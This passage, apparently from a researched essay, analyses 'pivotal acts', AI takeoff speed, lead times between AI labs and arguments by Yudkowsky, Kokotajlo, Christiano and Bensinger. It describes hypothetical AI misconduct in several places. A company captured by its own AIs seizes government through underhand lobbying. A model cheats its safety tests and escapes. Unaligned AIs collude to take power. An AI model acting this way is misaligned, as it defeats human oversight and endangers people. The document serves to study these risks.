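Other projects could also join forces against the leader. Kokotajlo expected them to find this hard, because he thought AI progress depended largely on a few talented people talking face to face, which is harder to pool than trade. He added that a successful coalition would count as one project. His forecast of a single winner could therefore hold even if the winner were an alliance of most of the world's governments, but few people would call what such an alliance did unilateral.

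### The mistake about lead time

Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his original argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. His model showed that the leader's hoard of secret ideas grows, but not that a rival would need longer to catch up.

He compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them increases as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The formula above assumes this case, in which every project keeps all its ideas secret. If 90 percent of each car's acceleration came instead from a strong wind blowing on both, the front car would still get slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in seconds would become much smaller. The wind stands for published research, which speeds up every project.

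Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival gains 10 new ones a year, so the rival needs three years to catch up. If research then becomes ten times faster, mostly because of public discoveries, the rival gains 100 ideas a year and closes the same gap in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

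If the lead in months shrinks at the same rate as the doubling time, the exponent doesn't change, so a project that starts 1.26 times as capable as its rival is still 1.26 times as capable after progress has become ten times faster. The late rise from 1.26 to 11 depends on the follower staying four months behind, which is least likely when most progress is public.

Kokotajlo still defends two parts of the argument: that a lead of between about four months and three years would probably be decisive in a gradual takeoff, and that leads of this length are fairly common today, though there is newer evidence on the size of recent leads. He gave up the argument that a leader could easily keep such a lead for years. A company known to be ahead can protect its lead by attracting talented people and investment, collecting more data from its users, and lobbying for regulations that keep competitors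 out. But a project that refuses to sell its innovations gives up income, and competitors that do sell theirs can put the money into further research. Kokotajlo thought the factors in the leader's favour would have to be very strong to offset the automatic shrinking of its lead.

When a commenter suggested that the core claim had survived, Kokotajlo agreed that a decisive advantage was still possible but said that his corrected argument led to nearly the opposite conclusion. The result depends heavily on how concentrated research is, because the more widely it is spread, the harder it is for anyone to get far ahead. Kokotajlo guessed that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably be enough to give a single corporation a decisive advantage.

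Another commenter asked whether a project's power depends on its lead in ideas rather than its lead in time. Kokotajlo thought this might be a better model. If so, a shorter lead in time isn't a loss in itself. The project's power would depend on whether its hoard of ideas ever grows as large as the one that 30 years' progress gave an industrial power, and a project that begins three years ahead has only a tenth of that.

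Kokotajlo and Christiano also disagreed less than it had seemed. To Kokotajlo's surprise, Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted only that a smaller body such as a corporation could do it. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company, usually one already taken over by its own AIs, gradually gaining control of the American government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and some underhand methods, rather than going to war with the United States. This makes the route more plausible for a misaligned AI than for the careful project MIRI hoped for. A project that plans to do one limited thing and then stop has little use for capturing a government over several years.

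### Would a government let the project act?

Police could still arrest the members of a project that was far ahead of its rivals. In 2021 a questioner asked Yudkowsky whether a major government would back the team behind an act such as melting the world's GPUs. If not, the questioner expected the nearest authorities to arrest the team as soon as it acted, confiscate the AI and force the team to use it for other purposes.

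Yudkowsky replied that melting GPUs was a deliberately unrealistic example. An AI that could safely find and melt every large collection of GPUs on Earth could probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to, so arresting its operators might not be easy. But he couldn't see how any project would realistically get into this position, even if somebody solved alignment. He didn't think that the owners of the big AI laboratories, or their governments, would knowingly approve a pivotal act. The least implausible route he could name was for Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, to form an isolated team or make an emergency pact with Singapore. He didn't know how to solve this problem, which he considered real but much easier than alignment.

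The questioner doubted that Singapore would be enough. A small country that had just helped destroy a great deal of other people's property would face enormous legal and diplomatic pressure, and several larger governments would be tempted to take the AI for themselves. Someone else pointed out that few countries would want to threaten Singapore if its ally could find and melt any object it chose. That may be true, but an AI that must also hold off hostile governments for as long as they remain hostile needs more abilities than the minimal one MIRI wanted, and its task is much broader.

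A gradual takeoff makes seizure more likely, and likely to come sooner. If an AI goes from unimpressive to overwhelming in a week, officials may not know that there is anything to seize. In the scenario Christiano described to Filan, the leading company is one of the most closely watched organizations on Earth. He expected governments to protect their domestic AI industries because AI would matter in a war and no country wants its critical infrastructure to depend on software it can't maintain. He also thought industrial spies would steal a lot of the technology, although thieves usually lag some way behind.

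In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". He is writing about rival states, and he expects the United States to guard AGI secrets as closely as the designs of its newest bombers and submarines. If he is right, a company would be unlikely to keep control of its AI until a pivotal act became possible.

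*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the comparison. Much of the supply chain for bombers and submarines is private and open, and a government might likewise protect military uses of AGI without taking over the whole industry. The essay accepts that governments would fight hard to lock everyone else out if AGI were a single system that could do anything on command, but says this is less certain if AGI were more like "intelligence on tap", a general service with many customers. A pivotal act, however, needs something close to the single powerful system, so a government has more reason to step in as a project gets closer to being able to carry one out.

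A government could still act through its own project. If it seized a company's project, the decision would pass to a state with the army, territory and legal powers that the company lacked. Officials might then use the AI to end the acute risk period, or to gain an advantage over their rivals.

### How much power does an act need?

Kokotajlo asked what it takes to be able to conquer the world, and a pivotal act might take less. One commenter on his review suggested that an AI controlling more than half of the world's economic output could probably win by military force alone, and proposed this as an upper limit on what conquest requires. Nobody in that discussion had a good lower limit. The conquistadors defeated large states with what the commenter called relatively small technological advantages, so economic output may be a poor guide to the minimum.

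How much power a pivotal act needs depends mainly on whether others can resist it. Success in enforcing a worldwide ban on AGI projects against unwilling states depends heavily on the leader's advantage over them. In a gradual takeoff those states have strong AI of their own, so even a project with a good lead may fail. But some acts, such as designing a device that nobody has a defence against, might require only a certain level of ability. A project with a four-month lead would be the only one able to perform such an act for four months, whether capability doubles every year or every week.

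A four-month lead might not give a project enough time to act alone. Yudkowsky distinguished between an AI that can massively transform the world and one that can lastingly prevent its destruction. He warned that if a project needs much more than six months to get from the first to the second, or if others already have similar technology, somebody else will build the AI that ends the world. If that step took five months, rivals would catch up a month before the project was ready.

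## How large are the leads today, and is takeoff still expected to be gradual?

The leading AI companies are usually weeks or a few months apart, which is too small a lead for any of them to overpower the rest at the current pace of progress. But several people who follow the question closely now expect AI to speed up its own development within a few years. Christiano, who made the main case for a gradual takeoff, appears to be one of them.

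### How far ahead is the leading company?

The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2026 it listed every model since GPT-4 that beat all earlier ones on release, and counted the days until the next such model came out. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Another 17 models took the lead between then and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

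A model typically stays on top for seven weeks, but a company can lead for longer by releasing a new model that beats its own. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, and then its o1 led for another 98. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 times that the record passed from one company to another between GPT-4's release and November 2026.

Epoch's scores and release dates give a rough estimate of lead time, which neither count measures. The table shows how long each model was out before another company released a higher-scoring one.

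| Model | Released | First rival to score higher | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 84 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) or an earlier model | 96 to 165 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 98 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 84 |
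| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | None by 28 May 2026 | At least 84 |

Since GPT-4, rivals have mostly taken between two weeks and three and a half months to pass the leading model. Some of these gaps depend on tiny differences in score. Grok 4 beat o3 by less than a fifth of a point, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch treats any increase as a change at the top, and it says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. It also recalculates the index as it adds benchmarks, so old scores change slightly.

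The race stayed close through most of the autumn of 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a two-point lead is roughly seven weeks of progress. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Astra was tied for first with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was just behind them at 166.

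A larger gap then opened. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, eight points above Argon, or nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate. Argon may not be the right comparison, though, because Google had released other models by then. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate index run by the company Artificial Analysis. The same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) put OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. It is too early to know whether Anthropic's lead will last or a competitor will catch up within weeks, as competitors usually have.

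### How far behind is everyone else?

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Its developer can't take it back once it's released, so the time open models take to catch up with the best closed models suggests how long a new capability stays limited to a few companies.

Epoch AI measured this lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To test for significance, it repeatedly redrew its benchmark results at random and recalculated the scores. The open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of these draws. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

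Four months is generous to open models, because Epoch credits them with a tie whenever the data can't rule one out. If Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag would be six months. The average difference in scores was eight points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch also suspects that its method understates the gap, since open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. In October, Mantell and Stewart put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

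The gap between countries is larger and has been more stable than the gap between companies. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led its index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the gap might grow to nine months. The United States had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms, and American companies had made it harder to train other models on the outputs of their own. The best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for Fable 5.2, though part of this difference comes from a recent change to the index that counted against Chinese models. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the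 United States and about 10 percent to China.

Kokotajlo and Christiano agreed that a major state is more likely than a company to get far enough ahead, and these figures fit that view. Kokotajlo thought a lead might become decisive at about four months. Most recent leads between companies are shorter than that, while the average American lead over China is well over it. An American company could benefit from the national lead only if its American competitors, or its own government, let it.

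### What do public rankings miss?

Epoch can score only models for which it has enough results, and it notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For example, PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers after the model had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

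Release dates can distort the ranking of companies if some keep their models private for longer than others. For example, if company A appears to be two months behind company B but keeps its models private for four months longer, it is actually two months ahead. Outsiders can't rule this out from release dates, and a project planning to act alone would have good reason to encourage them to think it was behind.

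A private model can also help its developer build the next one. Outsiders would see the benefit only when the company released a later model, and by then the company might have a better one in private. Public rankings are therefore least reliable when one company's AI does much of its research and the company has stopped publishing the results, which is the situation that matters most for a pivotal act.

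Benchmark scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a company can run. Two companies whose models score equally well are not equally powerful if one has enough chips to run ten times as many copies, because its AI could do far more work.

### When would AI research feed on itself?

AI progress has sped up in recent years. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, around the time companies began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to train them by rewarding success. Over the next two years, the best score on Epoch's index rose in a roughly straight line, almost twice as fast as it had over the previous two.

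A better training method should cause a jump to a new steady rate of progress, whereas the rate should keep rising if AI were speeding up its own development. Fable 5.2 scored higher than the earlier trend predicted, but a single model is weak evidence of a new trend. The index also isn't measured in units of economic output, so a steady rise in points might correspond to very rapid growth in what AI systems can do.

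In 2025 the research group Forethought studied when this process would keep going without any new chips, which it called a software intelligence explosion. The answer depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of all the research effort so far. Once AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient also does twice as much research on the same chips. If *r* is above 1, this gain outweighs the growing difficulty and each doubling arrives sooner than the last. If *r* is below 1, the doublings get slower. In the simplest version of the model, each one takes

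2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before it.

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. If *r* is 2, software becomes 64 times as efficient in about 18 months. If *r* is 1, the same improvement takes three years, and if *r* is 0.5, it takes more than 31 years. Like *k* in Yudkowsky's reactor comparison, *r* has a threshold at 1. But *r* explicitly accounts for later improvements being harder to find, and it can fall as software approaches whatever limits it has.

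Forethought guessed that such an explosion had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into one. Three years of progress in one would be very fast, but still far slower than the leaps over days or weeks in the earliest scenarios.

Cunningham and others concluded in a September 2026 paper that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. This is evidence against an explosion being under way already. It's much weaker evidence about what will happen if AI takes over the work that human researchers still do, because the loops get stronger as the human share of the work shrinks.

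### Who expects a fast takeoff now?

Kokotajlo now works on forecasts with the AI Futures Project. In April 2026, he moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). AI reaches this milestone when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030.

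Their main evidence was the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo revised his estimate of its doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. These changes are mostly about when AI research becomes automated. They matter for the speed of takeoff only if automation then makes progress much faster, as Kokotajlo expects.

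Kokotajlo discussed this in November with Ege Erdil, a more sceptical AI researcher. They each estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce, before 2029, AI more competent than any human expert. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent and Erdil at around 20 percent. Erdil therefore gives substantial weight to a sudden acceleration, even though he expects a fairly long wait for full automation, with a median date of 2040.

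Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. Evaluators prefer tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, whereas real work is messier. Between June and October 2026, the length of the research tasks that AI systems completed inside OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is some of the best evidence against an imminent takeoff, because it concerns the kind of work that would have to speed up for a takeoff to happen. But it covers only a few months, and Naam has little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable detail.

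If Christiano has changed his mind, that would matter most for the history of pivotal acts. In 2021 he reportedly put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. In 2026 a LessWrong commenter wrote that Christiano had recently told them he now put the chance of a slow takeoff, by his own test, at only 40 percent, which would make a fast takeoff more likely. The 40 percent figure is a second-hand report of a private conversation.

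Christiano's public statements in November 2026 point in the same direction. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In the Hinton Lectures, his lecture series on AI safety that month, he predicted much faster gains within a year or two. He expects AI to start automating AI research as it already has mathematics (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). In his view, AI brought more advances in mathematics that October than the previous decade had (BetaKit, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). He acknowledged that AI research is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts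 far more money.

These are predictions about what AI will be able to do, while his test is about economic growth. But an early takeoff leaves less time to pass the test. Suppose world output grows 3 percent a year in 2025 and 2026, and AI transforms the economy soon after the end of 2028. For output to double over the four years from 2025 through 2028, it would have to grow about 37 percent a year in both 2027 and 2028. So someone could lower their probability of a slow takeoff just because they expect powerful AI sooner, without coming to believe in a sudden leap.

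A fast takeoff by this test also doesn't mean that one AI leaves every other behind. Another participant in the same LessWrong discussion, who had broadly shared Christiano's predictions, found it completely implausible around 2018 that an AI would improve itself within days or months before anything comparable existed. The newer forecasts don't require such an AI. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is close to the one he might have given in 2016.

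### What would a three-month lead be worth?

Today's short leads are strong evidence that no company could currently impose its will on the others. If capability doubles every year, a company three months ahead is only about 1.2 times as capable as its nearest rival. But if automated research cuts the doubling time to a month, a three-month lead makes the company eight times as capable as that rival.

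But the lead might not stay at three months. As Kokotajlo came to accept, it shrinks if most discoveries are public. It might not shrink in a software intelligence explosion, because the discoveries would come from AI systems inside a company that had no need to publish them. Its competitors would then have to automate their own research and go through the same stages later. If they stayed three months behind, the gap in capability would grow very quickly.

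Theft could erase a lead. Christiano told Patel that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. He also worried that a company that delayed using such a system for safety reasons might lose it, or the techniques for building it. A project that hoped to use its lead to make its AI safe before acting would face the same problem, since waiting would give others more time to steal its work, and a successful thief would need less than three months to catch up.

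## Why did Yudkowsky argue in 2022 that a pivotal act is still necessary?

Yudkowsky thought a pivotal act was still necessary because he expected the ability to build a lethal AI to keep spreading until somebody careless had it. His essay *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, lists 43 reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Most concern the difficulty of alignment, and only a handful near the start argue for a pivotal act. Their argument doesn't depend on one AI leaping ahead of all others within days, so Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff doesn't refute it.

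### A deadline that restraint only postpones

Yudkowsky had warned in 2008 that better hardware would put a fatal AI within more people's reach, and in 2022 he added that published improvements in algorithms do the same. He guessed that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and he expected much weaker developers to follow. He argued that if the strongest developers all held back, they would only postpone the disaster, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

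If the first lethal AI cost $10 billion to train, and the cost of building an equally capable one halved every year, an agreement not to build it among everyone able to spend more than $1 billion would work for a little over three years. After ten years, anyone with about $10 million could build the AI. The real cost might fall faster or slower, but the example doesn't depend on how quickly AI transforms the economy or how far ahead the leader is.

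Yudkowsky doubted that even the strongest developers would all hold back. He gave the example of Facebook's AI laboratory, whose leaders openly dismissed talk of AGI safety. A safe but weak AI built by a careful developer wouldn't stop Facebook from destroying the world six months later. He therefore argued that while only one or a few projects have AGI, one of them has to use it to do something large enough to prevent others from building unaligned AGI.

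He thought this task required an AI that could kill everyone but reliably wouldn't. He compared such an AI to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators maintain the properties that keep it stable. As in his 2008 plan, the project had to succeed on the first try. It could learn a lot from weaker systems, but it couldn't rehearse the act a thousand times, because other people would notice the failures.

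Yudkowsky said he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal act with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also tested other people's alignment proposals by asking how each would help align a system able to shut down all the world's GPUs. In his experience, many proposals failed this test because they applied only to systems too weak to do that or gave no way to align a stronger one.

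A LessWrong reviewer who went through the essay point by point in 2026 thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong about restraint. Training a leading model had become far more expensive since 2022, and making and running such models required the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people. The reviewer concluded that existing governments could hold AI back for more than two years if they were serious about it. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had never denied this, since he claimed only that restraint can't last forever.

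The cost of the best model rises because developers keep building better ones, while the cost of matching last year's model falls. High costs therefore limit the number of developers who can build dangerous models at first, but not permanently. The length of this delay matters a great deal because, by Yudkowsky's definition, a delay is pivotal if somebody uses the time to solve alignment. A treaty that lasted for 20 years might therefore qualify without any help from AI.

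### What does "melt all GPUs" stand for?

Yudkowsky had already made much of this case in a written conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, in September 2021. He expected that after somebody built AGI, there would at best be a period of three months to two years in which very few actors had it. One of them would have to use that time to stop the others. His example was to build self-replicating nanomachines that work in the open air, and to use them only to melt all GPUs.

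Yudkowsky deliberately chose an unrealistic example, since such an act would be needlessly hard to align. He had an easier one in mind but did not name it, because it too was outside the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable ideas. With the unrealistic example, he could discuss how much power an act needs while reassuring anyone shocked by it that he did not plan to carry it out. In 2022 he called it a mild overestimate of the power required.

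His claim is hard to check without knowing what the act is. If the act needs far less power than worldwide nanomachines, a much weaker AI might be enough. If it needs nearly as much, an AI that could do it would probably be almost as hard to align as one that could build the nanomachines.

Destroying chips isn't enough either. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that melting the world's GPUs would be pivotal only if something also prevented people from making new ones. In Yudkowsky's fuller version, the nanomachines would also stop anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU. But other commenters saw ways around this. Ordinary processors can do much of the same work, developers can spread training across many separate computers, and chip designers could learn what the nanomachines detect and make a chip that they miss.

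A defender answered that a project with such nanomachines could make further moves too. That is reasonable, but the single act then becomes worldwide enforcement against people who keep trying to evade it, until alignment is solved. The AI, or whatever it leaves behind, would have to behave well throughout. With this requirement, "melt all GPUs" looks less like an overestimate of what a pivotal act requires.

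### Could a weaker AI do it?

Yudkowsky argued that giving a safer AI a smaller job wouldn't work, because "there are no pivotal weak acts". Such an act would need an AI weak enough to be harmless even if unaligned, yet strong enough to prevent any other AI from destroying the world a year later. The act would also have to be something people can't already do without AI. He thought nothing met all these conditions, because an AI too weak to be dangerous couldn't stop capable developers who don't want to stop, and if people could stop them without AI, they could do so today.

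The argument depends on three levels of ability: *H* is what people can do without AI, *S* is the highest level at which an unaligned AI is still harmless, and *P* is the lowest level that is enough to stop everyone else. A pivotal weak act exists if *P* is above *H* but no higher than *S*. Yudkowsky infers that *P* is above *H* because people can't solve the problem now, and he thinks *P* is also well above *S*, so an AI would become dangerous before it could stop everyone else. He could be wrong about either comparison.

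Ngo looked for an AI that would be useful without being capable enough to be dangerous, and suggested one that proves mathematical theorems far better than people do. Yudkowsky thought it might be possible to build one fairly safely, and said he would immediately make it the top research priority if proving theorems could save the world. But he knew of no pivotal act that consisted only of proofs. He considered Ngo's other suggestion, an AI that does alignment research, more dangerous than one that designs nanomachines, because it would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in detail.

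Ngo also asked about an AI that only writes plans for people to carry out. Yudkowsky answered that he could easily write a harmless program that prints "go and save the world." But he argued that an AI would have to search very effectively through ways of changing the world to find a plan that would work and that nobody had thought of. He thought the danger came from that search, regardless of who carried out the plan.

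Yudkowsky doubted that developers could build a powerful but narrow AI because skills overlap. A system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, even if nobody wanted it to. The 2026 reviewer thought this had turned out wrong in the way that matters, because AI companies spend billions of dollars training particular skills, and those skills improve much faster than others. A commenter disagreed, arguing that developers can't push one skill far beyond the rest, and that models trained to write software also become better at legal work. Another participant sided more with the reviewer, because recent training had improved other skills less than it might have.

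This is some evidence against a strict version of the red-car argument, but it comes from systems that could not have stopped every other AI developer. It doesn't show that an AI could learn to do that while remaining harmless in every other respect.

Yudkowsky also focuses on how well an AI thinks and says little about how much work it can do. The reviewer reported that by April 2026, AI systems could test dozens of weak points in a program overnight, using methods the reviewer could understand. Many copies of a fairly ordinary AI might likewise inspect records from every large data centre, which people could do in principle but perhaps not fast enough. Even if each copy were harmless, together they would do something new. This works only if governments cooperate, because the copies couldn't force a hostile state to open its data centres.

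### Is it true that people can't do it now?

Governments could shut down large GPU clusters without help from AI, because they have police, armies and control over much of the chip supply chain. In 2022 they lacked the will to do so. So the fact that nobody has stopped AI development doesn't show that stopping it takes superhuman ability. Yudkowsky wrote that people couldn't solve the problem because others of about equal ability opposed them, but those opponents could change their minds.

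Ngo's two milder candidates for a pivotal act rely on this. In one, monitoring of all potential AGI projects becomes good enough for the United States and China to work on a joint project without each fearing that the other is secretly racing. In the other, arguments or demonstrations of the danger frighten important decision-makers into slowing progress. Neither requires an AI that can overpower anyone. Ngo predicted that Yudkowsky would not find them pivotal enough, and thought their disagreement was partly about geopolitics.

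In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky dismissed using GPT-4 to improve public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He thought this would be "cool" but wouldn't stop Facebook from building a dangerous AI six months later. He is probably right about Twitter arguments, and an AI persuasive enough to change most people's minds might well be dangerous. But if an AI does something alarming in a well-run test, officials can take the result seriously even if the AI argues badly. They would need to believe the evidence and have enough time to act on it.

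The dilemma is a strong argument against the hope that a harmless AI could stop determined opponents by itself, but a much weaker one against the hope that AI could help bring about political change, because *P* falls if the opponents become willing to stop. Yudkowsky had reasons to doubt that they would, but these are judgements about governments and companies, and they don't follow from how intelligence works.

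*Pivotal Acts are easier than Alignment?* also questions whether a pivotal act needs superhuman AI. Even if people could disable the world's AI hardware without it, new chips would be a harder problem, because they would have no powerful AI to stop anyone from rebuilding.

### Bensinger's version

Rob Bensinger of MIRI set out a more formal argument in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for one with explicit premises and a conclusion. It concerns "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as people do. In simplified form, the premises are:

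1. By default, such an AI will want to kill all humans if it understands its situation, can do so, and doesn't value human survival.
2. By default, it won't value human survival.
3. By default, developers will make early systems capable enough to understand their situation and kill everyone.
4. If no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination comes first, these defaults make it very likely that early systems will kill everyone.
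5. Very probably, no such breakthrough will come first.

"Early" means within five years of a developer correctly recognizing that it can build such an AI within a year. Pivotal acts appear in a sub-point of the argument rather than in its main premises. If dangerous AI spreads widely, somebody will run it without adequate safeguards, so the obvious use for an AGI is to prevent this. But Bensinger expected even the most careful developers to fail, by default, to build an AGI that could carry out a pivotal act safely. He expected others to catch up within months or a few years, and noted that nobody had needed ten years to match GPT-3 or ChatGPT.

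Yudkowsky also allowed that a strictly enforced global ban could stop the spread without a pivotal act. He wrote that a complete worldwide halt would lift the deadline, but he didn't treat a halt as a realistic option. Anyone who thinks a ban is achievable can therefore accept most of his argument about danger and still reject the need for an AI to carry out a pivotal act.

Bensinger's preferred example of a pivotal act is milder than melting GPUs. A project uses AGI to help build whole-brain emulations, which are detailed software copies of human brains, and runs thousands of copies of its best thinkers. At 1,000 times normal speed, they would have nearly three years to think for each day that passed outside. They could watch the world's AI projects and intervene only when one was about to become dangerous. The uploaded researchers in Yudkowsky's Arbital article were mainly meant to solve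 alignment before anyone built a dangerous AI, whereas Bensinger's would also stop other projects from building one in the meantime.

Bensinger thought the monitoring would then be fairly easy, and that the hard part was building the emulations and the hardware to run them. He also thought that leaving the world unwatched for five years after the invention of AGI would be close to suicidal, that three years was clearly too long, and that even one year carried a lot of risk. The project would therefore have to develop brain emulation very quickly, which might take a dangerously capable AI. Its operators would also need a way to intervene in other countries' projects, even if they chose their targets carefully. This act would do less damage than melting GPUs, but it might not need a much weaker AI.

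### Which steps need a fast takeoff?

The steps in the argument depend on different things:

| Step | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Ever weaker developers become able to build a lethal AI | The spread of chips and ideas |
| Restraint by the strongest only delays this | The same spread, and the lack of a lasting worldwide ban |
| Somebody has to stop the rest | The spread, and at least one developer being careless |
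| Governments will not do it in time | Largely a fast takeoff |
| The task needs an AI strong enough to be dangerous | How much weaker AI and willing governments could do |
| One project can do it before others catch up | A fast takeoff or a very long lead |

Gradual progress doesn't undermine the first three steps of Yudkowsky's argument. The leading companies are only weeks or a few months apart, so his estimate that five more actors would catch up within two years looks conservative. A careful project might have several dangerous rivals almost immediately.

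Takeoff speed matters most in the step about governments. Bensinger wrote that expecting sudden, rapid gains was possibly the main reason he and his colleagues were more pessimistic than others about how governments would respond. He expects sudden gains because he sees AGI as a new invention that today's systems don't contain in an early form. If he is right, governments can learn only a limited amount by watching today's AI, whereas they could have years of increasingly relevant evidence if AGI grows out of existing systems.

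The 2026 reviewer observed that the sharp jump Yudkowsky described had not happened, even though companies were already using AI heavily in their own research. One reply was that danger can appear suddenly even when ability rises steadily. Several models in a row might pass their safety tests, and then a slightly better one might be able to cheat on them and escape. Gradual progress would then give people more time, but much of the evidence they collected would be falsely reassuring.

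A gradual takeoff has mixed effects on *P*, the level of AI power the task requires. It raises *P* because rivals with strong AI are harder to stop, but it might also lower *P* if experience with weaker systems makes governments more willing to cooperate. A gradual takeoff weakens the last step of the argument most, because Yudkowsky wanted the act to happen while only one or a few actors had AGI. Still, the act could be necessary even if it were impossible, which would be consistent with Yudkowsky's view that humanity was on course to fail.

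Some people hope that many AGIs would keep one another in check. Bensinger tentatively doubted that many would exist before one could destroy the world, and thought it would make little difference if they did. AIs that don't value human survival have no reason to protect people from other AIs, and they might cooperate to take power. But this argument assumes that essentially none of the AIs are aligned. If developers align some of them, those AIs could help defend people against the rest, a possibility Christiano raised in his answer to Yudkowsky.

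## Could ordinary uses of aligned AI make a pivotal act unnecessary?

Ordinary uses of aligned AI could make a pivotal act unnecessary if they kept unaligned AI weak until people had solved alignment. Christiano argued along these lines in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his June 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*. He thought the search for one decisive act led to unrealistic ideas about the future and about what AI laboratories should do. In his view, many separate uses of AI could each reduce the danger without any one of them having to end it. His critics mostly doubt that defenders could keep up with attackers without doing things that governments and the public would forbid.

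Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that the world might respond in a totally unproductive way. He expected AI to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognizable within years rather than decades, and possibly within months.

### Research, warnings and "free energy"

Christiano lists, without giving examples, three ways aligned AI can shorten the acute risk period. It can advance alignment research, convincingly demonstrate the danger of unaligned AI, and use up the "free energy" that might otherwise let an unaligned AI grow explosively.

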